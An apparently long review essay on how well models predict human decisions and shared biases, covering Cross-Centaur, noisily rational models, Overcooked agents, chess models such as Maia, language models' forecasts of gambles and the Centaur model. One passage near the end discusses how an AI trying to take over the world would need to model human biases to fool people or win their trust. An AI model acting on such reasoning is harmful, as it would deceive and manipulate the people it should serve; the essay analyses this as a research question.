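The evidence that people prone to one bias are also prone to others is weak. *Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov, 2015) reports tests of seven biases in 243 students. Six of the tests were reliable, but the correlations between biases were below 0.20, so one bias explained less than 4% of the variance in another. Unreliable tests can't account for much of this. If both tests had a reliability of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true one of about 0.29, which still explains only 8% of the variance. *Measuring Individual Differences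 in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) reports surveys that combined 13 bias tasks. Among 1,279 respondents, the answers within each survey were only weakly correlated.

Stango and Zinman's *We are all behavioral, more or less* reports more hopeful results from a nationally representative sample. Biases were positively correlated within a person, especially after correcting for measurement error, and four common factors could summarise 20 measures of biases and standard preferences. Students resemble one another more than the general public does, which would lower the correlations between biases in a student sample. But because there are four factors rather than one, a predictor would still need data on several kinds of behaviour to estimate where a person falls on them.

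General facts about a person are weak predictors of their biases. In the repeated American survey, demographics, cognitive skills, personality, patience and risk aversion together explained an average of 6% of the variance in a bias. Ruggeri found no demographic variable that consistently predicted choices between gambles. The fact that Ruth is a 45-year-old accountant is therefore of little use for predicting her biases, which requires a record of her behaviour.

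### What one person's record adds

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, measured in log loss how much such a record helps. They recruited 601 people in the United States through an online platform. Each took part in six tasks, three from each of two families, which took about 36 minutes in all. There were four families:

- *Bandit* tasks, named after slot machines, ask people to choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they have to discover.
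- *Tradeoff* tasks involve risk or delay, such as choosing between two lotteries or between money now and money later.
- *Structure* tasks ask people to find a pattern, for example by working out which figures belong to group A.
- *Social* tasks ask people to divide money or contribute to a common pot.

The public version of the data covers 591 people and 261,551 decisions, or about 440 decisions each.

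The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, and trained it on a large collection of earlier psychology experiments to make their own version of the Centaur model. They then trained it further on their new data. In each example, the model received a description of one task, a person's record in that task and a description of a target task, and learned to predict the person's choices in the target task. They called the result Cross-Centaur and tested it on people whose data they had kept out of training.

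To find out whether the model was using information about the person, they repeated the test with a stranger's record in place of the person's own, and then with no record. The table gives the average log loss. The last column is the difference in loss between using a stranger's record and using the person's own.

| Target task | Right person's record | Stranger's record | No record | Gain from the right person |
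| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 | 0.024 |
| Tradeoff | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 | 0.068 |
| Structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.006 |
| Social | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 | 0.054 |

The right record helped in every family, but only slightly. The largest gain, for tradeoffs, is equivalent to raising the probability of the person's actual answer from 0.42 to 0.45. The gain for structure tasks is close to zero. This ordering is plausible because people can differ indefinitely in their tastes for risk, delay and sharing, while most people doing a structure task are looking for the same right answer. Much of the individual information may therefore concern preferences rather than biases, since a person who refuses every gamble may simply dislike risk.

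Training on other people's choices made a far larger difference than having the right person's record. Without that training, Qwen3-8B had a loss between 1.34 and 1.76 across the four families, even with the right person's record. Cross-Centaur's loss with a stranger's record was 0.48 to 0.89 nats lower than Qwen3-8B's, an improvement 7 to 100 times the gain from switching to the right person's record. Some of this improvement came from learning how the tasks work and what form the answers take, so not all of it reflects shared biases. Still, most of what the model learned about these choices was not specific to any one person.

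The results look different when broken down by how closely the record resembles the target. These are again gains over a stranger's record.

| Target task | Record from the same task | Another task in the same family | A task in another family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Tradeoff | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

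Knowing someone's lottery choices helps predict their other choices about risk and delay, but barely helps predict how they will share money. The gains in the last column are so small that they could be training noise, since retraining with a different random seed typically changed the loss by a few thousandths of a nat.

Asano and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer between families because Cross-Centaur beats Centaur even when the record comes from a different family. But a stranger's record from a different family works practically as well as the right person's, so the improvement can't owe much to knowledge of the individual. A separate test of the model's internal states supports this for risk. The researchers could tell whether someone was above or below the median in risk-taking 75% of the time from the person's record in another tradeoff task, but only 48% of the time, no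 better than chance, from a record in another family. This also fits the low correlations between biases in the psychological studies.

The gains in the tables only approximate the individual term. The model's input includes the choices the person has already made in the target task, so by the tenth choice it contains some information about the person even if the record at the start came from a stranger. This makes the comparison understate how much knowing the person adds. The comparison can also overstate it, because the model has learned to rely on the record and a stranger's record can make its predictions worse. In the second group of drivers, whose probabilities were 0.95 and 0.65, replacing the average forecast with each driver's own probability reduces the loss by 0.077 nats. Starting from the forecast for a randomly chosen driver, the same step reduces it by 0.174 nats. A model trained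 from the start without personal records would be a fairer baseline.

Everyone did all of their tasks in one short study, so a bad mood or a wish to finish quickly would count as individual information here, even if it were gone the next day. Laboratory tasks also leave little room for quirks like Ruth's, which depend on a particular bridge and a particular winter. The individual term could be considerably larger in daily life, where people have different histories with the things they choose between.

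These results suggest that if an imitator learns from numbered households, as in Cohen's proposal, the number would help mainly in situations similar to ones already on record for that household. In an unfamiliar situation, the program would have to rely on what people in general do, and its copies of different people would behave too similarly. Cross-Centaur already shows a mild form of this. In a two-option bandit task, the researchers compared the points each person lost through bad choices with the loss implied by the model's predictions. The two correlated at 0.84, so the predictions distinguished good players from bad ones, but they varied less from person to person than the people themselves did.

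## Do predictors that include shared biases beat models of noisy but rational people?

Most of what Cross-Centaur learned about people's choices was true of people in general, but people share good sense as well as biases. The simplest rival theory, the *noisily rational* or Boltzmann-rational model, includes only the good sense. It assumes that people tend to do whatever is best for them and that all their mistakes are random. If it predicted people's behaviour as well as models that include shared biases, anyone who only wanted forecasts could ignore the biases.

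### The formula and its limit

In the noisily rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / Σ exp(β × value of b)

The sum runs over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action takes nearly all of the probability. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues report that researchers often just leave β at 1. They found that setting it too high is particularly harmful for inferring what people want.

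The formula fails when most people prefer the worse of two actions. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had people stack cups together with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The researchers encouraged people to score as many points as they could, but in the lab people built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

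For these two actions, the formula gives the unstable tower a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), because its average value is one point higher. The table shows what happens for three values of β if people actually build it 25% of the time.

| | Probability of the unstable tower | Average log loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
| β = 5 | 0.99 | 3.76 |
| True probability | 0.25 | 0.56 |

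The model does best by setting β to 0 and giving both towers equal probability, which loses 0.13 nats per choice. A negative β would fit the choices between towers, but it would also predict that people prefer a guaranteed 10 points to a guaranteed 20. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary between situations. This makes the model more flexible, but as long as β is never negative, the model still predicts that people are at least as likely to choose the better tower as the worse one.

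Kwon and colleagues compared this model with a "risk-aware" one based on cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 theory. The risk-aware model uses the same formula, but first transforms the rewards and probabilities to reflect how people perceive them. For example, it can shrink the difference between large rewards and exaggerate small probabilities.

These two distortions have opposite effects here, so their sizes matter. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, 20 points become 14.0 and 105 points become 60.1, while the 20% chance feels like 26%. The unstable tower is then worth 0.26 × 60.1, or about 15.7, which is more than 14.0, so the model wrongly predicts that most people will build it. Kwon and colleagues avoided this by fitting the parameters to their participants' choices. In an online version with 50 people, the fitted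 risk-aware model matched the choices almost perfectly, while the noisily rational one was off by about 0.27 nats, assuming the reported logarithms are natural. But the researchers compared each model with the same choices they had fitted it to, so the result shows that the risk-aware model can represent the bias, not that it would predict new choices equally well.

In a driving study, including a shared bias improved predictions when the bias led people to the worse option. Thirty people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. They could stop and pay a fine for being late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most stopped, whether the light had a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red. At 95%, stopping was the better choice, and the risk-aware and noisily rational models were equally accurate. At 5%, accelerating was better, and the risk-aware model fitted the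 choices much more closely. When the researchers made one option far better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time. A noisily rational model predicts such choices well without including the bias.

With the risk-aware model, teams also finished faster and the robot arm travelled a shorter distance. When its model instead predicted that people would build the unstable tower, the arm often reached for the same cup as its partner and had to change its plan. The test was small, with ten people who each completed one final trial per model.

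### Risky choices and completeness

People may prefer the stable tower simply because they dislike risk. A noisily rational model can allow for this by replacing points with a measure of satisfaction that grows more slowly than the points do. To find out whether biases explain anything beyond such preferences, we need to compare how much of people's behaviour each theory accounts for.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure for this. A theory's *completeness* is the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that it captures:

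completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a naive forecast, and the theory uses its best-fitting parameters. The lowest possible error is usually above zero, because nobody can predict decision noise. This minimum also depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster sees only the gambles and not who is choosing, differences between people are unpredictable too.

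For example, the first of the two 1979 questions offered a 45% chance of winning 6,000 or a 90% chance of winning 3,000, and 14% of people chose the larger prize. The second offered the same prizes with chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, and 73% chose the larger one. Within each question, both options have the same average payoff. The table uses log loss as the error and a coin toss as the baseline.

| Forecast | Larger prize, first question | Larger prize, second question | Average loss | Completeness |
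| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0% |
| Noisily rational, values money | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0% |
| Noisily rational, dislikes risk | 14% | 50% | 0.549 | 72% |
| Actual shares | 14% | 73% | 0.494 | 100% |

The third row is a noisy version of expected utility theory. A dislike of risk explains the first question perfectly but leaves the forecast for the second just below 50%. The bias about tiny probabilities could account for the remaining 28% of the predictable variation. Prospect theory can capture some or all of that 28% by giving those probabilities extra weight.

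Two questions are far too few to judge a theory on, since any theory with a couple of adjustable numbers might fit them. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that a popular version of prospect theory has high completeness on a broader range of gambles. The task was to predict *certainty equivalents*, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a lottery with two possible prizes.

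High completeness can also mean that a theory would fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2023), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this by fitting theories to synthetic data. They call a theory restrictive if it fits these data badly, and they find that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead scores the whole range of predictions that a theory makes, so a theory scores lower if many of its parameter settings fit badly.

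*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) shows that the score also depends on which lotteries the experimenters choose. Kahneman and Tversky picked their questions to expose departures from expected utility. On a set of questions where one option was usually far better than the other, the noisily rational model would score much higher.

Larger data sets can show whether a theory of bias is still useful once a model has been trained on thousands of gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on Choices13k, a collection of more than 13,000 choice problems, and required some of the networks to follow the form of a classic theory. These networks did comparatively well with little data, but with plenty of data the best predictor was a less constrained network in which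 the value of one gamble could depend on what the other offered.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky et al., 2025) combines the two approaches in a model called BEAST-GB. BEAST is a theory in which people estimate the average payoff of each option and also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes in a biased way. The researchers gave BEAST's predictions and related behavioural features to a standard learning algorithm. The resulting model was more accurate than neural networks trained on large amounts of choice data. In an earlier competition with far fewer problems, Plonsky and colleagues had found that learning algorithms needed such psychological features to do reasonably well. More data makes a built-in theory of bias less important, but such a theory still helps predict risky choices.

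### Cooking with a partner

A gamble involves only one choice to predict, but in a joint task people make many choices in a row, and a bad prediction can disrupt everything that follows. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and get the same reward for each soup served. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it.

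The researchers trained some agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others within a population of different agents. Neither kind trained with people. For a third kind, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the games to train a neural network to predict a player's next action from the current situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. They then trained the third kind of agent with this network as its partner.

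Sixty people recruited online then each played with one type of agent. Overall, the agents that had practised with the imitation scored higher than both other types. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, where the imitation was a poor model of people. In some cases, teams of a person and one of these agents outscored pairs of people.

The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In another they usually went round in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

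This shows that agents do worse with people when they expect people to behave like them, but not that human bias is the reason. Filling the bottom pot isn't irrational, and it would have worked with agents trained to expect it. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitation had helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, because training in a population should then have had the same benefit, but didn't.

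Later work suggests that the right kind of variety does help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the agent CoMeDi prepared for partners with many conventions. In one of the kitchens, people scored higher with it than with an expert human partner. But the variety has to include what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that ignored a partner's attempt to make tomato soup and spoiled it by adding onions. Preventing this required including some training partners whose preferences don't earn the highest score.

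In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) used the same game to test the noisily rational model directly. They argued that its main fault is that it treats each mistake as independent of the last. If the bridge is the better road, the model predicts with the same confidence that Ruth will take it tomorrow, no matter how often she has taken the ring road. But people repeat their choices, whether from bias or habit.

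They solved this by applying the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions or routes. The probability of a policy is proportional to exp(β × the average total reward from following it). Good policies get most of the weight at first, but consistently bad ones get some too. The predictor then updates these weights using Bayes' rule.

Suppose Ruth's neighbour considers only two policies, giving a weight of 0.8 to "takes the bridge nine times in ten" and 0.2 to "takes the ring road nine times in ten". He starts with a probability of 0.26 that she will take the ring road. This rises to 0.65 after he sees her take it once, and to 0.86 after he sees her take it twice.

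Overcooked has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a set of random numbers along with the situation, and each set of numbers produces a different policy. They used it to simulate thousands of games, then trained a second network to predict each action from the game so far. This method needs no human data, but the researchers have to know what the players are trying to achieve.

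On recorded games between people in three of the kitchens, neither the noisily rational model nor a self-play agent predicted better than random guessing in any kitchen. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution had less than three minutes of data on each player, but it was nearly as accurate as a behaviour-cloning model that had to train on other people's games in the same kitchen. Agents that trained with the Boltzmann Policy Distribution also cooperated better than agents that trained with the noisily rational model, but only with a simulated person as the partner.

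The new model assumes that people are fairly close to optimal and tend to repeat themselves, and it learns the rest from each person's own behaviour. Its success comes from reducing the individual part of the loss, not from information about shared biases. Behaviour cloning, which learns from other players' behaviour, was about equally accurate. In such a repetitive task, a short record of one person can therefore make up for having no data on anyone else. Cross-Centaur's gains from a personal record were also largest when the record came from the same task.

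### Chess

Chess provides a much larger supply of human decisions, and engines that can judge how good each one was. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from the website Lichess to build Maia, a set of nine neural networks. They adapted the design of AlphaZero, which had learned to play by competing with itself, but trained Maia to predict the move that a person made instead of the best one. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow range of ratings, from 1100 to 1900. (The average rating on Lichess was 1525.)

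The researchers then compared Maia with two strong engines, Stockfish and Leela. They left out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with little time left. The table shows how often each model predicted the human move for the group of players it predicted best.

| Model | Players it predicted best | Moves matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
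| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

The deepest Stockfish matched the moves of 1900-rated players about five percentage points more often than those of 1100-rated players. It was also the best Stockfish model of players at almost every level, and making Stockfish look fewer moves ahead did not make it better at predicting weak players. Each Maia network, by contrast, did best with players close to the level it had trained on. Even in Maia's worst case, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated players, it matched 46% of moves.

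These results also count against the noisily rational model. Changing β affects that model's log loss, but its most likely move is always the best one. If its move values came from the deepest Stockfish, its most likely move would match the move people played exactly as often as Stockfish's does, at most 41.1% of the time in these groups.

Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in positions with only one good move, so it can't come only from people favouring one of several equally good moves. Almost every version of Maia also beat every version of Leela at predicting serious mistakes, although all the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. Since a Maia network has no information about the individual player, what it has learned must be common to many people. Some of it is also common to different skill levels, since the networks trained on 1100- and 1900-rated players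 predicted the same move in 65% of positions.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict *blunders*, which they defined as moves that reduce a player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Half of the test cases were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. A separate network predicted whether more than a tenth of the people who reached a common position would blunder there, and was right 76.9% of the time. Mistakes therefore cluster in certain positions, but a noisily rational player would also blunder more often in positions with many bad moves and only one good one, so the clustering alone isn't evidence of bias.

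Later models have extended the lead. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several on the same 884,049 positions. The original Maia matched 51.6% of human moves and its successor, Maia-2, 52.0%. Allie, a 2025 model that treats a game like a text, matched 55.9%. The researchers' own Maia-3 matched 57.1%, and *Matilda* (2026) describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Models of single players can be more accurate, but *Matilda* notes that fine-tuning the original Maia on one person needed at least 5,000 games to gain four or five percentage points.

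Models can't be expected to match nearly 100% of moves, because players of the same strength choose different moves, and so does the same player on different days. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, object that the match rate penalises models for this variation. When they added a limited search to their models of world champions, the match rate fell, but the models' overall pattern of play moved closer to the champions'.

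A model can predict weak players accurately without being a weak player itself. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. From the network's internal states, they could tell whether chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, applied to a position. Across 172 concepts, they were right about 96% of the time, and the rating made almost no difference. By retraining only the last layer, they raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. So at low ratings, Maia-2 still has much of the information it needs to play well, but it has learned to predict weak players' mistakes.

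### When can a system do without the biases?

Cohen's third claim was that any system that has to predict people, including an AI trying to take over the world, must model their obvious shared biases. He argued in *Just Imitate Humans?* that such an AI would need to work out how people would respond to its plans and how to fool them.

Carroll and colleagues give two small examples. In the first, an agent plays against a person and expects the person to make the best reply. It chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the second, the agent and the person share the reward. The agent chooses a move that will earn 8 points if the person does their part, but the person makes a mistake and the pair gets 1.

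In a purely competitive game, planning for the best possible opponent guarantees a minimum result, and the opponent's mistakes can only improve it. An AI in direct conflict with people could therefore ignore their biases if that minimum was enough. If good play by the humans would defeat it, it would need to know where they are likely to go wrong. It would also need to know this if, like the cook who needs a partner, its plan relied on people to trust it, work for it or buy from it. So "any system" is too strong, although most realistic plans would probably involve people in one of these ways.

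Leaving out a shared bias always makes an imitator worse, but its designers may not have to describe the bias in advance. Maia, for example, learned human errors from millions of games without being given a list of them. Built-in assumptions are more useful when there is little data, and they needn't be about particular biases. The assumption that people repeat themselves was enough to make the exponential formula work in Overcooked, but it would not help predict a stranger's first choice between two gambles. Predicting that choice requires either a theory of how people treat risk or records of many other people's choices.

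Large amounts of data help only if the model can represent the pattern. Muni, Derman and colleagues write in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* that standard imitation methods assume that people maximise their average reward and that their choices depend only on the current situation. The second assumption makes predictions worse even in chess, where the board and a few extra facts contain everything relevant to choosing the best move. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted moves substantially better when it was also given the previous seven positions, perhaps because people stick to plans they have already begun.

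## Do language models reproduce human biases when they predict people?

The chess model Maia learned human errors from millions of recorded moves. Large language models are first trained in much the same way, but on text. If people who write about lotteries tend to overrate tiny chances, a model will predict their words better when its predictions account for this tendency than when they assume careful arithmetic. The model could therefore learn the bias without anyone describing it.

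But writing is an imperfect record of behaviour. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, note that books, news articles and blog posts go through rounds of editing that remove mistakes. Writers may also misjudge other people. Psychologists have found that when people infer what someone wants from their choices, they assume the choices were almost perfectly rational.

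Later training can move a model further from human behaviour. Developers reward models for answers that human raters prefer, and they reward many newer models for solving mathematical problems correctly. A model trained to calculate may work out which gamble pays more on average even when asked which one people choose.

It also matters what researchers ask. Suppose the choice is between a sure $50 and a 60% chance of $100. They can test three things:

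- the model's *own choice*, by asking which option it would take
- its choice *in a role*, by asking it to answer as Ruth, a 45-year-old accountant
- its *forecast*, by asking what share of people would take the gamble

Only the last is a direct prediction about people. Answers given in a role become a prediction when researchers repeat the question many times and count the results. A model's own choices are weaker evidence, because a model can choose well and still predict people's mistakes, as Maia-2 did in chess.

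### Forecasts by the models of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 9,831 choices between two gambles from the Choices13k dataset. They asked the models to forecast one participant's choice, to forecast the share of participants who chose each gamble, and to choose in a participant's place. The results were similar across the three tasks, so the table covers only the first. It compares the forecasts with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher *expected value*, or average payoff. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

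| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

All five models' forecasts were closer to the expected-value rule than to people's actual choices. The reported errors imply that GPT-4o forecast the gamble with the higher expected value in 97% of problems, while most people chose that gamble in only about 74%.

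When the models answered without reasoning first, their forecasts followed the rule less closely, but they also correlated less with people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with the rule fell to 0.41 and its correlation with people to 0.60. Its answers looked like a mixture of two strategies, one that used the probabilities correctly and one that ignored them. GPT-4o's forecasts came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to forecast what monkeys would do.

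The forecasts were overconfident, which a correlation of 0.6 does not show. A model that reasoned first gave the same answer every time, which amounts to giving one gamble a probability of 100%. Its log loss would be infinite if even one person chose the other gamble. Mean squared error penalizes such forecasts less severely, and on that measure GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o both scored 0.16 with reasoning. Without reasoning, three of the four models tested had smaller errors, between 0.11 and 0.14, probably because the researchers collected many answers per problem from those three, which made their forecasts less extreme. Even so, a forecast of 50% for every problem would have had an error of only about 0.05, calculated from the published figures.

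This failure may be hard to notice in conversation, because people also overestimate how rational others are. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed the models 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked which choices showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, which correlated at 0.98 with a model of rational inference. A system can therefore reason about other people much as people do and still predict their choices badly. The researchers did not ask people to predict choices between the same gambles, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o was worse at it than a person would be.

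### Are newer models more human-like?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, February 2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 people in the United States. The study used three pairs of gambles similar to the classic ones, and varied the order, the wording and whether the options involved gains or losses. The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value rule, while the leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5.

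Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conversational models departed from maximising expected value, but often in ways that people didn't. For example, swapping the order of the two gambles or describing them as losses changed the models' choices much more than it changed people's.

Ge and colleagues used open-weight models to trace the difference to training. When they compared versions of the same model, the version that followed the rule was consistently the one trained in mathematical reasoning. Other parts of the training seemed to matter little. When the researchers replaced the gambles' stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, every leading model became more human-like, perhaps because it no longer had a given probability to multiply.

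*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a study of older models, seems to point the other way. It separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. One preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky. People receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a second version, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

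On preference questions, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the human majority on one question out of six, Claude 3 Haiku on three, and Claude 3 Opus on four. On belief questions, which have a statistically correct answer, larger and more advanced models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two out of ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. In a related task that involved forecasting a series of numbers, smaller models expected highs and lows to last longer than they did, an error people also make. Larger models were more accurate.

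Claude 3 Opus therefore looks fairly human in this study but too rational in the one by Liu and colleagues. One possible reason is that Bini and colleagues used famous questions, whose usual human answers appear in many textbooks. The thousands of computer-generated problems in Choices13k have no textbook answers for a model to recall. The tasks also differed, since Bini and colleagues asked the models to choose, while Liu and colleagues asked them to forecast people's choices.

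The two teams also speculate, without testing their ideas, about how training on human ratings affects models. Bini and colleagues suggest that it makes models' preferences more human-like, while Liu and colleagues suggest that it may teach models what raters expect of a chatbot rather than how people behave.

### Playing a person

Giving a model a role can move it away from the expected-value rule, but often moves it too far. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning pushed several families of models towards maximising expected value. They then studied the effect of emotion, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. With reasoning on and no emotion, the model weighed probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little sign of loss aversion.

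Fear makes people somewhat more cautious. When the prompt asked Qwen3-4B to feel even mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. Adding a pattern associated with fear directly to the model's internal states produced smaller shifts that still depended on the payoffs, which is closer to how people respond, but the effects were less reliable. A population simulated with the prompts would correctly become more cautious, but would greatly exaggerate the effect.

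Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had better results with *status quo bias*, the tendency to stick with the current option. A chatbot offered 1,100 people choices, such as between teaching jobs at two colleges. Some people read that they already worked at one of the colleges, while others chose between two new offers. The researchers also varied how demanding the conversation was before the choice. They then gave agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-5 each participant's demographic details and the earlier part of the conversation. The agents closely reproduced the human biases, although the models differed in how well they matched people.

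The scenarios came from a well-known study of status quo bias, so the models had probably read about the effect. This makes the predictions weaker evidence about whether models reproduce biases that nobody has named yet, though it doesn't make them less accurate.

The newer studies by Ge and colleagues and Tak and colleagues show that reasoning models choose rationally, but they don't show that the models predict rational choices by other people. A reasoning model could in principle use its extra thinking to recall what psychologists know about gambling when it predicts people's choices. The models of 2024 didn't do this well, and we would need to repeat the Choices13k test to find out whether those of late 2026 do.

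### Training on recorded choices

Training a language model on people's recorded choices is a more direct way to teach it how they behave. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, did this on a large scale to make the model Centaur, whose design was later adapted for Cross-Centaur. They first rewrote data from 160 psychology experiments as text. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each entry gives an experiment's instructions, followed by everything one participant saw and did.

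The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They froze its parameters and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters on one pass through the data, computing the loss only on the words that recorded a human choice, so the model did not learn to predict the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

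They then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of training. They compared it with the original Llama and 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, including a version of prospect theory. The table gives the average log loss.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
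| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur's advantage over Llama is equivalent to raising the predicted probability of the person's actual choice from 0.56 to 0.64. Llama was almost as accurate as the specialised models without special training on behaviour, though its input included each person's earlier choices in the same session.

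The other rows test how far the learning transfers. The first test replaced the spaceships in a Psych-101 task with magic carpets. The second used a bandit task with three options, whereas those in Psych-101 had either two or more than three. The third tested logical reasoning, which no experiment in Psych-101 covered. Centaur beat Llama in all three. The comparison with specialised models is less fair in these tests, because the researchers had to set those models' parameters using the most similar experiment in the training data.

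Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur as an imitator by feeding its own choices back to it instead of a person's. In a two-option bandit task, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another task, some people plan ahead while others repeat whatever was rewarded before. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two, so it was not just imitating an average person.

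### Shortcuts and explanations

Centaur's critics doubt that it achieved these scores by understanding the tasks. If someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a model can predict them with an average loss of 0.50 nats per choice, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, without knowing what the options are. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than them when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

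Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made three changes to the text of four tasks on which Centaur had done particularly well:

- They removed the instructions. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four, so it was still predicting what the original participants had done.
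- They removed everything except the participant's choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks.

Critics argue that Centaur relies on statistical cues instead of following the instructions. However, it did best on every task when the text was intact, so it made some use of the context.

A predictor can legitimately use the fact that people repeat themselves, which also made the exponential formula work in Overcooked. But this changes how to interpret the average loss. A model can score well on long sessions by following each person's pattern of choices, while capturing less of the biases that people share. Those biases matter most for a person's first choice in a new situation, when there is no pattern to follow. The specialised models also used one set of parameters for everybody, so some of Centaur's lead may come from adapting to individuals.

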